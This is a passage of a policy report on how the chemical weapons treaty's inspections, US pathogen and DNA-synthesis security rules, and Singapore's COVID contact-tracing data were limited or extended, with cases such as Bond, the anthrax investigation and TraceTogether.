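Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors made 2,053 visits to destruction sites to watch their disposal, according to NACWC. The United States destroyed the last of that stockpile in July 2023, Chemistry World reported. This was 11 years after the treaty's final deadline in 2012, and the other members had settled for extra reporting.

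### Challenge inspections and managed access

Routine inspections check only what a state has declared. If a member state suspects that another is hiding something, it can demand a challenge inspection of any place on the other's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, describes the early steps of the procedure, which runs as follows.

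1. The accusing state sends a request to the director-general and to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. It has to name the place and explain its suspicion.
2. The director-general informs the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.
3. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. To do so, three-quarters of all its members (31 states) must judge the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead.
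4. The inspectors and the accused state negotiate the boundary of the site, and the inspectors can check vehicles leaving it. The state must let them inside within 108 hours of landing.
5. The inspectors have 84 hours on the site unless the state agrees to more. They report to the Council, which also considers whether the accuser abused its right and should pay for the inspection.

Once inspectors are inside, the rules on managed access apply. The host may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether certain chemicals are present. If a base has many similar buildings, the host can ask inspectors to choose some at random. But if it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. A state that covers a secret aircraft could, for example, let inspectors take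 swabs from the hangar floor.

Twelve hours' notice and 108 hours of negotiation could together give a cheating state five days to clean up, but removing every trace of a chemical agent is difficult. Samples that inspectors took in Syria in August 2025 from decaying barrels buried in soil still contained a chemical agent, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

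Nobody knows how well the procedure would work, because no state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the treaty came into force, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). In March 2026 the director-general gave a long account of the organisation's work that mentioned no requests, and no later request has become public.

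Members have instead asked the OPCW for help on their own territory, as Britain did after Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, was poisoned with a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. Such a request doesn't oblige the suspected attacker to admit inspectors.

One reason for the reluctance may be the risk to the accuser. In 1993 the United States insisted that a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. A search in a Saudi port found none, and China demanded an apology. A challenge inspection that found nothing would similarly embarrass the accuser, and might clear a state that had hidden its weapons well. The accuser may also have to reveal how it knew where to look, and could face a challenge inspection in return.

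Disuse has left some preparations incomplete. By May 2025, 51 members had not told the OPCW which airports or other entry points its teams should use, and 107 had given no information on radio frequencies. Either gap could delay an inspection that is supposed to start within hours.

### Protection of trade secrets

In addition to the managed-access rules on what inspectors can see, the Confidentiality Annex protects the information they take away. It limits what they may collect, requires them to sign a secrecy agreement, and lets each state decide how secret its own data are. The OPCW's handbook on declarations confirmed this last right (OPCW 2008). The director-general must investigate suspected leaks and can discipline staff. In serious cases, he or she can also waive an inspector's legal immunity so that a national court can try the case.

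Under the Annex, the OPCW is not liable if its staff leak confidential information. The US Congress addressed this gap with a law that lets a company sue the US government if an OPCW employee takes its trade secrets.

The best-known threat to the OPCW's secrets has come from outside the organisation. In April 2018 Dutch officials expelled four Russian military intelligence officers after catching them beside its headquarters with hacking equipment in a car. Between its Council sessions of October 2025 and March 2026, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and one advanced malware campaign. Rules for inspectors do not protect against such attacks, so the amount of data the OPCW holds is important.

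### Warrants under the US law of 1998

The US Constitution protects people and businesses against unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that even workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner turns them away. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 therefore requires the government to ask for the owner's consent before an OPCW inspection and, if the owner refuses, to ask a judge for a warrant.

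For a routine inspection, an American judge issues an administrative warrant. The US government has to show that the plant is subject to the treaty and that the OPCW selected it by neutral criteria, but it needs no evidence of wrongdoing. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the search will find evidence of a crime. The treaty allows for this by letting a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches. But an accusing government might not want to show its intelligence to an American judge, and nobody has tested what would happen then.

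Congress also tried to prevent function creep. An FBI agent must accompany each inspection team, but the Act bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from going along, so a company need not fear that a weapons inspection will double as a pollution inspection. This simple form of purpose limitation also excludes officials who might have noticed a dangerous leak.

Two other provisions do more than protect companies. One lets the president refuse any inspection that could threaten national security, and the other bars samples from leaving the United States for analysis. The treaty gives members no general right to refuse inspections on security grounds. If other members claimed the same power to refuse, a state with hidden weapons could use it to keep inspectors out altogether.

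### Bond v. United States

The same Act made it a federal crime to possess or use a chemical weapon, as the treaty requires. Its definition of a weapon includes almost any chemical that can kill, injure or temporarily incapacitate people or animals, unless the person has it for a peaceful purpose.

In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her best friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond took an arsenic compound from her employer and bought potassium dichromate, a chemical used in printing photographs, on Amazon. Over several months she put the chemicals on Haynes's doorknob, car and mailbox 24 times, in what Marquette Law School's *US Supreme Court Review* describes as a failed plan to poison Haynes. The powder was easy to see, and Haynes's only injury was a minor burn, which she rinsed with water.

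Local prosecutors did not bring charges over the chemicals and suggested that Haynes call federal officials, according to the Washington Post. Postal inspectors then set up cameras and identified Bond. Federal prosecutors charged her with stealing mail and with two counts of possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

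Bond argued that Congress had no power to punish a local assault, which was a matter for Pennsylvania. According to the New York Times, the government replied that its power to make treaties was enough. It relied on *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 ruling on a treaty to protect migratory birds, in which the Supreme Court held that if a treaty is valid, so is the law that carries it out.

On 2 June 2014 all nine justices sided with Bond. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, avoided the constitutional question. He reasoned that nobody would ordinarily call Bond's chemicals a chemical weapon, and that Congress would have said so clearly if it had wanted federal prosecutors to take over ordinary assault cases from the states. He wrote that the government's reading would create "a massive federal anti-poisoning regime". Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito thought that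 the Act did cover Bond's conduct and that this part of it was unconstitutional.

The lawyer Lawrence Ebner complained in *The Curious Case of a Jilted Wife's Chemical Weapon* (2014) that the Court had altered the plain meaning of the statute. He had a point, since an arsenic compound smeared on a doorknob to hurt someone fits the statute's definition. But Roberts's narrow reading had the advantage of keeping the ban in place for attacks that resemble terrorism or war. Striking down the law as applied to Bond could have cast doubt on how the United States carries out other treaties.

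No international inspector was involved in Bond's case. The treaty's limits on inspection worked as intended, and the function creep came through a criminal law that Congress had written without comparable limits. The Supreme Court corrected it, but only seven years after Bond's arrest. It also noted that prosecutors had rarely used the law for purely local crimes, so her case was not a sign of routine misuse.

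### What Syria did not declare

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, as the United States was threatening air strikes and weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships took away in 2014. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

Syria's declaration was false. From 2014 the OPCW raised 26 issues about missing or inconsistent information, and had resolved only seven by May 2026. Syrian forces meanwhile kept using chemical weapons. A sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 killed more than 80 people, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Russia then vetoed the investigation's renewal.

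In June 2018 the treaty's members voted to let the OPCW identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. This was a large new power, but the members debated it openly and restricted it to one country. In 2020 the OPCW's investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in March 2017. Syria ignored a 90-day deadline to correct its declaration, and in April 2021, four years after the attacks, it lost its right to vote and hold office in the organisation. This was a mild penalty for gassing civilians. Syria could still attend meetings, as Fadel Abdulghany, head of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*.

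Syria opened up to inspectors only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The OPCW now has information on more than 100 other places that may have had a role in the weapons programme. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the same type as those that hit Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Russia's delegate accused the OPCW of assigning blame too quickly. By August Syria had destroyed 42 bombs under inspection, the first such destruction there since 2014, the Syrian state news agency reported in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). In November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

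Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a base near Aleppo. Poor security delayed the OPCW's visit until January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

The Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, although 19 of the 26 issues were still open. Members had agreed the previous November that the Council could take progress into account. Abdulghany defends the decision as a response to real cooperation, and it gives other governments some reason to open their files. But Syria regained its vote without meeting the conditions members had set in 2021.

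### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first director-general. Members re-elected him unanimously in 2000, a year early, for a term that would have lasted until 2005. He then tried to persuade Iraq to join the treaty, which would have brought OPCW inspectors into the country while the United States was considering an invasion.

In early 2002 the US government demanded that Bustani resign, accusing him of financial mismanagement and ill-judged initiatives. He said the real reason was Iraq. When he refused to go, the United States, which paid about a fifth of the budget, called a special session of the members. On 22 April they dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

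Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful. The judges found the stated reasons too vague and held that letting member states dismiss officials at will would expose those officials to political pressure. They awarded him his lost salary and 50,000 euros for moral damage, but did not decide whether Iraq was the real reason for his dismissal. By the time of the ruling, his successor had been in office for a year and the invasion of Iraq had taken place.

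The treaty has detailed rules to stop inspectors from leaking a company's formula, but it gave the head of the organisation little protection from its largest funder. The tribunal's ruling may deter another dismissal of this kind, but it is a weak deterrent for a government willing to let the organisation pay compensation.

### Whether restraint weakened enforcement

There is a good argument that the OPCW's limits made it weak. It cannot begin a challenge inspection, however strong its suspicions, and its member states have never requested one. When the United States accused Sudan's army of using chemical weapons in the country's civil war, the director-general told the Council in March 2026 that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative". Syria kept chemical weapons for more than a decade after joining, and civilians died in chemical attacks. Inspectors certified the destruction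 of Russia's declared stockpile months before the Salisbury poisoning, which Britain blamed on Russia.

The opposite argument is that the limits made so much inspection possible. The US Senate approved the treaty in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, and eight fewer votes in favour would have defeated it. The chemical industry supported ratification, but might well not have if inspectors could copy any file they liked. We cannot know whether the Senate would have approved the treaty without the safeguards, but concerns about confidentiality can defeat a treaty. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections under the ban on biological weapons, partly because it feared for business and defence secrets, even though that plan also included managed access.

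Syria is weaker evidence against the treaty's limits on inspection than it first appears. The OPCW had wider powers there than the treaty normally gives it, including access to any undeclared site that a member state named. Inspectors lacked good information about where to look, a civil war made travel dangerous, and Russia protected the government from punishment in the Security Council. These problems, rather than managed access, protected Assad's weapons. In Iraq, UNSCOM had almost unlimited legal access and still took four years to get an admission about biological weapons.

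On the evidence so far, the protections for companies and military secrets therefore seem to have hindered inspection little. The rule that only a member state can request a challenge inspection has probably hindered it more, because it leaves the decision to governments that also have to consider their trade, alliances and intelligence sources. Members could change that by letting the director-general start an inspection, subject to the same 12-hour veto in the Council. But that would make pressure of the kind that removed Bustani much more likely, so the director-general would also need stronger protection against dismissal.

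## Control of dangerous pathogens in the United States after the 2001 anthrax letters

American laws on dangerous microbes came out of an emergency, unlike the law that prosecutors used against Carol Anne Bond, which followed years of treaty negotiation. In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Biologists had long worked under safety rules meant to prevent accidents, and after the letters Congress added criminal penalties and police checks on biologists.

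### From shipping rules to background checks

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, used a fake letterhead to order plague bacteria from a collection that supplies laboratories. Owning plague was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. In 1996 Congress told the federal health department to list the most dangerous microbes and toxins, known as select agents, and to regulate their transfer. From 1997 a laboratory had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) before it shipped or received a select agent. A laboratory that already had anthrax and did not transfer it did not have to report it. When the letters arrived in 2001, the FBI therefore had no complete list of places the spores might have come from.

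The PATRIOT Act of October 2001 addressed possession of biological agents for the first time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*. Anyone who keeps one without a peaceful purpose, such as genuine research, can be imprisoned for up to ten years. The act also barred "restricted persons" from select agents, including people with serious criminal records and many foreigners from countries the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism. According to the security scholar Judith Reppy, this act and a second one in June 2002 extended registration to every laboratory that had a select agent. A companion act, one of four statutes that Greenberger (2009) listed for a Senate subcommittee in *Strengthening Security and Oversight at Biological Research Laboratories*, covered diseases of animals and crops.

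Under these laws a laboratory registers with the CDC or the agriculture department, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. The laboratory must keep an inventory, control who enters and report any theft or loss at once, and federal inspectors visit to check that it does. Unregistered possession can bring five years in prison, and the 2002 act set civil fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an institution. Some agencies went further. The Defense Department, for example, has its own stricter security programme, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*.

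### Two suspects in the anthrax case

In August 2002 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, publicly called Steven Hatfill a "person of interest", a phrase with no legal meaning. Hatfill had worked at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Television crews filmed FBI agents searching his flat. The Justice Department told Louisiana State University not to use him on projects it funded, and the university dismissed him. Agents followed him so closely that one drove over his foot, and the police then fined Hatfill for walking dangerously.

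Prosecutors never charged him. He sued the government over leaks to the press, and in June 2008 it settled for about $5.8 million without admitting fault. In August prosecutors confirmed in writing that he had played no part in the attacks.

By then the FBI was investigating Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the same laboratory who had earlier helped it analyse the letters. Ivins died of an overdose in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing charges. A week later the Justice Department said that he had carried out the attacks alone, and it closed the case in 2010.

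The scientific evidence concerned a flask of spores in Ivins's care, labelled RMR-1029. Some spores from the letters grew into odd-looking colonies, and scientists working for the FBI traced the differences to mutations. They then looked for four of these mutations in more than 1,000 samples of the same anthrax strain, collected from laboratories in the United States and abroad. Eight samples had all four, and investigators traced each to Ivins's flask. Prosecutors also cited his unusual night-time hours in the laboratory shortly before the letters went out.

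The FBI asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review this work. Their committee concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not definitively establish where the spores came from. The results were consistent with the flask as the source, but the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and the FBI had not done enough to rule this out. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FBI had not properly measured the uncertainty in its genetic test results.

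Neither review cleared Ivins, and the committee did not consider his guilt. The FBI replied that its case had never depended on the science alone. Even a perfect genetic match would have identified only a flask, and more than 100 people had access to its contents, though the FBI said it had ruled out everyone except Ivins. He remains the strongest publicly named suspect, but no court tested the evidence against him.

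If Ivins did send the letters, the checks that Congress introduced would probably not have stopped him. He had no criminal record, and he kept his access to anthrax for years after the FBI began its checks. A panel led by a psychiatrist reported in 2011 that his medical history should have disqualified him from his post, and that the Army had failed to examine it. Regulators responded in 2012 by requiring laboratories with the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, to assess whether staff are suitable and to keep monitoring them. The 2026 review *Infectious bacteria as biological warfare agents* treats the letters as a suspected insider crime and calls for rigorous checks and continuous training.

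### Missing plague and harmless bacteria

Prosecutors soon used the new laws to charge people who had no apparent wish to hurt anyone. Tomas Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, had kept two vials of anthrax-infected cow tissue that he found while clearing out a broken freezer. In 2002 prosecutors charged him under the PATRIOT Act, then agreed to drop the case in return for community service. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* described fear among prominent American bioscientists after the first prosecutions.

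Thomas Butler's case frightened them more. Butler, a plague specialist at Texas Tech University, told the university in January 2003 that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. About 60 FBI agents came to Lubbock. Butler signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but later said the agents had tricked him into signing it. Nobody has established what happened to the vials.

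Prosecutors eventually brought 69 charges. The jury acquitted Butler of lying to the FBI about the vials and of smuggling plague into the country, but convicted him on 47 counts. Of these, 44 concerned money from drug companies that the university said he had diverted to himself. The other three concerned a package of plague samples he had sent to Tanzania without the required permit. He served a two-year sentence and lost his career.

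A jury did find Butler guilty of fraud, and requiring permits to export plague is sensible. But the dispute over money would probably have stayed between Butler and his employer if he had not reported the missing vials. The select agent programme depends on scientists reporting losses quickly, and a researcher who had followed the trial might well correct the inventory quietly instead of reporting that vials were missing.

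Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, made works about biotechnology with a group called Critical Art Ensemble. In May 2004 he woke to find that his wife had died of heart failure, and he called the emergency services. Police noticed laboratory equipment and bacterial cultures in the house, though Kurtz had no select agents. Federal agents detained him, searched his home in protective suits, and took his books, his computers and his wife's body.

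The bacteria were common and largely harmless, but a grand jury indicted Kurtz and Robert Ferrell, a geneticist, for mail and wire fraud. Ferrell had bought $256 worth of bacteria for Kurtz from a supplier that did not sell to individuals. In April 2008 a judge dismissed the indictment because it did not describe a crime. Ferrell, who was seriously ill, had already pleaded guilty to a minor mailing offence and paid a $500 fine.

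The police had reason to worry about unidentified cultures in a house where someone had just died. Six years earlier, the FBI had arrested Harris a second time over suspected anthrax that turned out to be a vaccine strain. The evidence of function creep is the prosecution that followed. Tests soon ruled out a threat to public health, but prosecutors kept pursuing Kurtz for almost four years over how he had obtained bacteria that a school might use.

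### The cost to anthrax and Ebola research

Years of paperwork could do more harm to science than a few prosecutions. Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues tried to measure the effect of the laws in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They collected papers on anthrax and Ebola, left out those the rules would not affect, such as review articles, and compared the years before and after 2002. To track unregulated research, they also counted papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia but is not a select agent.

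The fields grew. More papers came out each year, new researchers joined, and more institutions worked together. Yet the number of papers for each million dollars of federal funding fell sharply, as the review *Pathogen Security* reports:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
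| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Dias and colleagues concluded that select agent research had become two to five times as expensive. The Scientist reported the anthrax result under the headline *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, which somewhat overstated the evidence.

The laws' effect was probably smaller, because research on *Klebsiella*, a bacterium to which no new security law applied, also became more expensive per paper. Dividing each fall in papers per dollar by the fall for *Klebsiella* leaves a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax (5.7 ÷ 1.5) and 1.5 for Ebola (2.3 ÷ 1.5).

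Even these smaller numbers reflect more than the effects of the rules. *Pathogen Security* points out that the study did not consider changes in the kind of research or rising purchase costs. The government also spent heavily on biodefence after the letters. Some of the money went to vaccines and secure buildings, which produce few papers, and researchers new to the field needed time to publish. Papers per dollar would therefore have fallen for a while even without a new security law. Research on *Klebsiella* had no comparable funding boom, so the comparison can't correct for this. The rules very probably made research slower and more expensive, but the study can't show by how much.

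### What the rules may have prevented

The benefits of the rules are harder to measure than the burdens. No one is publicly known to have killed with a pathogen from an American laboratory since 2001, but this is weak evidence that the rules prevent attacks, because such attacks are so rare. If one would happen every 50 years on average without the rules, the chance of 25 years without an attack would still be about 61% (e<sup>−25/50</sup>).

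The number of refusals is no better as a measure. The FBI turns down fewer than 1% of the people it checks, and most of the people it refuses were presumably not planning an attack. Others may never have applied because they expected to fail, and there is no record of them.

Inventories also work less well for microbes than for uranium. An inspector can check for missing uranium by weighing it, but someone can take a tiny amount of anthrax from a flask and grow more without any vial going missing. Even keeping track of the vials is difficult. In 2009 the Army laboratory where Ivins had worked found more than 9,000 that were not in its database. Another Army site, Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, was registered and inspected throughout the period of about a decade when it mistakenly sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories. The shipments continued until a company noticed the error in 2015.

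The programme also depends on people registering. In December 2022 a city official in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. The building contained an unlicensed private laboratory full of biological samples. A House committee later reported that one freezer was labelled "Ebola" and that the CDC had declined to test the samples.

There is still a decent case for the basic rules. A man like Harris can no longer keep plague legally, and if another attack happens, investigators will start with a list of laboratories and names. Preventing even one attack like that of 2001, which the FBI estimated had cost more than $1 billion, would offset a lot of spending on compliance. The case for each further layer of security is weaker, because nobody has shown how much risk that layer removes.

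### The order of May 2025 and the ban on funding

The select agent rules mostly govern who may hold a microbe, while separate policies cover what federally funded scientists may do with it. These policies especially concern gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Supporters say this research helps predict outbreaks and design vaccines. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape, and the argument became much fiercer after the COVID-19 pandemic.

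A new oversight policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), in which he accused the previous administration of allowing dangerous work with too little oversight. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. It also ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other "countries of concern", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025).

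The replacement came more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and is likely to produce any of seven outcomes (United States Government, 2026). These include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. Purely computational research stays legal unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person.

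Scientists must state in writing whether a proposal falls under the policy. Doubtful projects go to a new national review board, whose members include experts in law enforcement and national security. Each year the board may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists declare to be outside the policy. If an approved experiment unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours.

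The penalties are financial, unlike the prison terms for possessing select agents without registration. A scientist or institution can lose current funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. One person's violation may count against the whole university. A scientist can be penalised for failing to recognise that an experiment has become dangerous, which is harsh when experts disagree about which experiments are dangerous.

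Experts disagree about the new U.S. rules on risky pathogen research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought its purpose was to discourage infectious disease research in general. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, and that the society's strategy chief argued for spending on safer laboratories instead.

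The pause that began in 2025 gives the critics some evidence. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), it stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, and the new policy kept them on hold until agencies had issued guidance and set up the review. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is an odd disease to dominate a list of pandemic dangers. But the older approach of regulating a fixed list of microbes would miss a dangerous new one that had not been added.

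The policy leaves the select agent rules in force and requires little of privately funded work. Universities that take federal money must report risky privately funded projects each year, but the policy only encourages companies with no federal funding to follow it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, has proposed extending its older safety guidelines, which cover genetic engineering, to all biological hazards. The comment period on the draft, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), closed on 19 October.

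### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Securing stored pathogens gives less protection if a laboratory can build a virus from its genetic sequence. Scientists did this with poliovirus in 2002, and private companies then began trying to prevent misuse of the technology, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. The health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024) then told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened, but it largely relied on the companies' own statements that they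 did.

A stricter policy replaced it on 5 November 2026 and will take full effect in October 2027. Suppliers to federally funded researchers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. New benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must not run a job until a verified screener has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. Buyers who break the rules face the same loss of funding as under the July policy. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

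Suppliers must also keep screening records and customer communications for at least eight years. These records would help investigators after an attack, and might have made the FBI's investigation of the 2001 letters much easier. They will also reveal what thousands of innocent laboratories are working on, so limits on who can search the records, and for what purpose, will matter more as they accumulate.

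Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomed the policy but warned that an attacker could order short fragments from several companies and join them together, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Gronvall noted that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use or other ways of altering a microbe. NIST has to write the standards and test the software, but the policy does not guarantee it any money for this work.

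The biggest gap is again private work. A supplier with no federally funded customers does not have to screen anything, and can undercut those that do. This partly explains why major DNA companies support a law that would bind all suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds unusual agreement between the two parties but warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own rules. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials demanded mandatory screening in a letter published as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Both chambers of Congress have bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, and NTI wants a merged version to become law early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

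## Use of health programmes by police and intelligence services

To trace COVID-19 infections in 2020, health authorities began recording where people went and whom they met. Within months, they had far more records than suppliers of synthetic DNA, who are only starting to build up data that investigators may one day want to search. Ministers in Singapore and Western Australia promised that the health data would be used only for contact tracing, although the police already had the legal power to demand it.

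### Central and decentralised contact tracing

Contact tracers look for people who have been near an infected person, so that those people can isolate before they infect anyone else. Few patients can name the strangers they sat beside on a train, so many governments introduced phone apps that used Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, to record which phones had been close together.

Suppose Anna and Ben, who don't know each other, sit together on a train for half an hour, and Anna tests positive two days later. Both have their country's tracing app. During the journey, their phones exchange random-looking codes that change often, so a stranger with a receiver can't easily track either of them.

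In a central system such as Singapore's TraceTogether, each code is the user's identity in encrypted form, and the health ministry has the key. *Another Look at Privacy-Preserving Automated Contact Tracing* (2020) describes how the ministry finds Ben:

1. Anna's phone stores the codes it receives from Ben's phone.
2. After her positive test, Anna uploads the stored codes to the ministry.
3. The ministry decrypts them, identifies Ben and looks up his phone number.
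4. A tracer contacts Ben and tells him what to do.

Apple and Google built a decentralised system for their phones. As *Dependability Engineering in Isabelle* (2021) explains, it adopted the main ideas of DP-3T, a design set out in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (2020). Here Ben's own phone does the matching:

1. Anna's phone makes a new secret key each day and derives its codes from that key. Ben's phone stores the codes it receives.
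2. After her positive test, Anna uploads her own keys, but nothing about the phones near her.
3. A server sends those keys to every phone with the app.
4. Ben's phone works out Anna's codes from her keys, finds them in its memory and warns him.

Suppose someone was murdered on that train and detectives want witnesses. Under the central system, the ministry can tell them that Ben was there. Under the decentralised system, the ministry has no record of Ben, so it can't name him even under a court order.

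Decentralised tracing still has privacy risks. *Bluetooth-based COVID-19 Proximity Tracing Proposals* (2020) notes that in the "low-cost" version of DP-3T, other people can link an infected user's keys to one another. Someone with receivers around a city could then reconstruct part of that user's movements. Decentralised tracing also gives health workers less information. They can't ring people to check that they are isolating, and they won't notice if ten people caught the virus in the same train carriage.

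A system can store data on users' phones and still be centralised. TraceTogether kept its codes on the user's phone, or on a small token for people without one, and deleted them after 25 days. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible, cited this as a protection for privacy. But the police could order someone to hand over the phone, and the government had the key to the codes on it.

### Singapore's assurance about TraceTogether

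On 8 June 2020 Balakrishnan said the government would use TraceTogether data "purely for contact tracing, period". Must Share News reports that by then the police had asked for the data in a murder investigation. They relied on section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets them order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation. Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, told Parliament that the police had made no other request, and that they got nothing useful from this one because the suspect had not installed the app.

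Police access to TraceTogether data became public because people kept asking about it. Late in October 2020 a member of the public asked Balakrishnan whether he was sure the police could not use the data in murder cases. His staff checked and told him that the police could use it and had already asked for it, according to Mothership (2021). The government discussed the matter privately, and in early December a member of Parliament submitted a question about it. Tan's *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021) confirmed on 4 January that the police could obtain the data.

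The next day, Balakrishnan (2021) said in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier." This is believable, since the code is a general law on criminal investigations and Balakrishnan trained as a doctor, not a lawyer. But it doesn't explain why he left a false assurance uncorrected for more than two months after learning it was false. Lim (2021), speaking for the opposition in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, pointed out that several ministers had given similar assurances since mid-2020.

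In February 2021 Singapore's Parliament passed a law that restricted police use of tracing data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. Officials who misuse the data face a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, two years in prison, or both (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act*, 2021). The law overrode the police's general powers, so it gave people more protection than they had in 2020, but less than Balakrishnan had promised.

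*TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (Balakrishnan, 2021) reports that about 92% of residents over the age of six had joined the programme by the end of April 2021, and only 1,155 had asked to leave. These figures are weaker evidence of trust than they seem, because the government had announced in October 2020 that people would need the app or token to enter many public places.

The government did keep its promise to close the system. *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, reports that officials had deleted all personal tracing data by 1 February 2024, except the data from the 2020 murder case. The police will keep that data indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction, even though it did not help their investigation.

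### Police requests for check-in data in Australia and Germany

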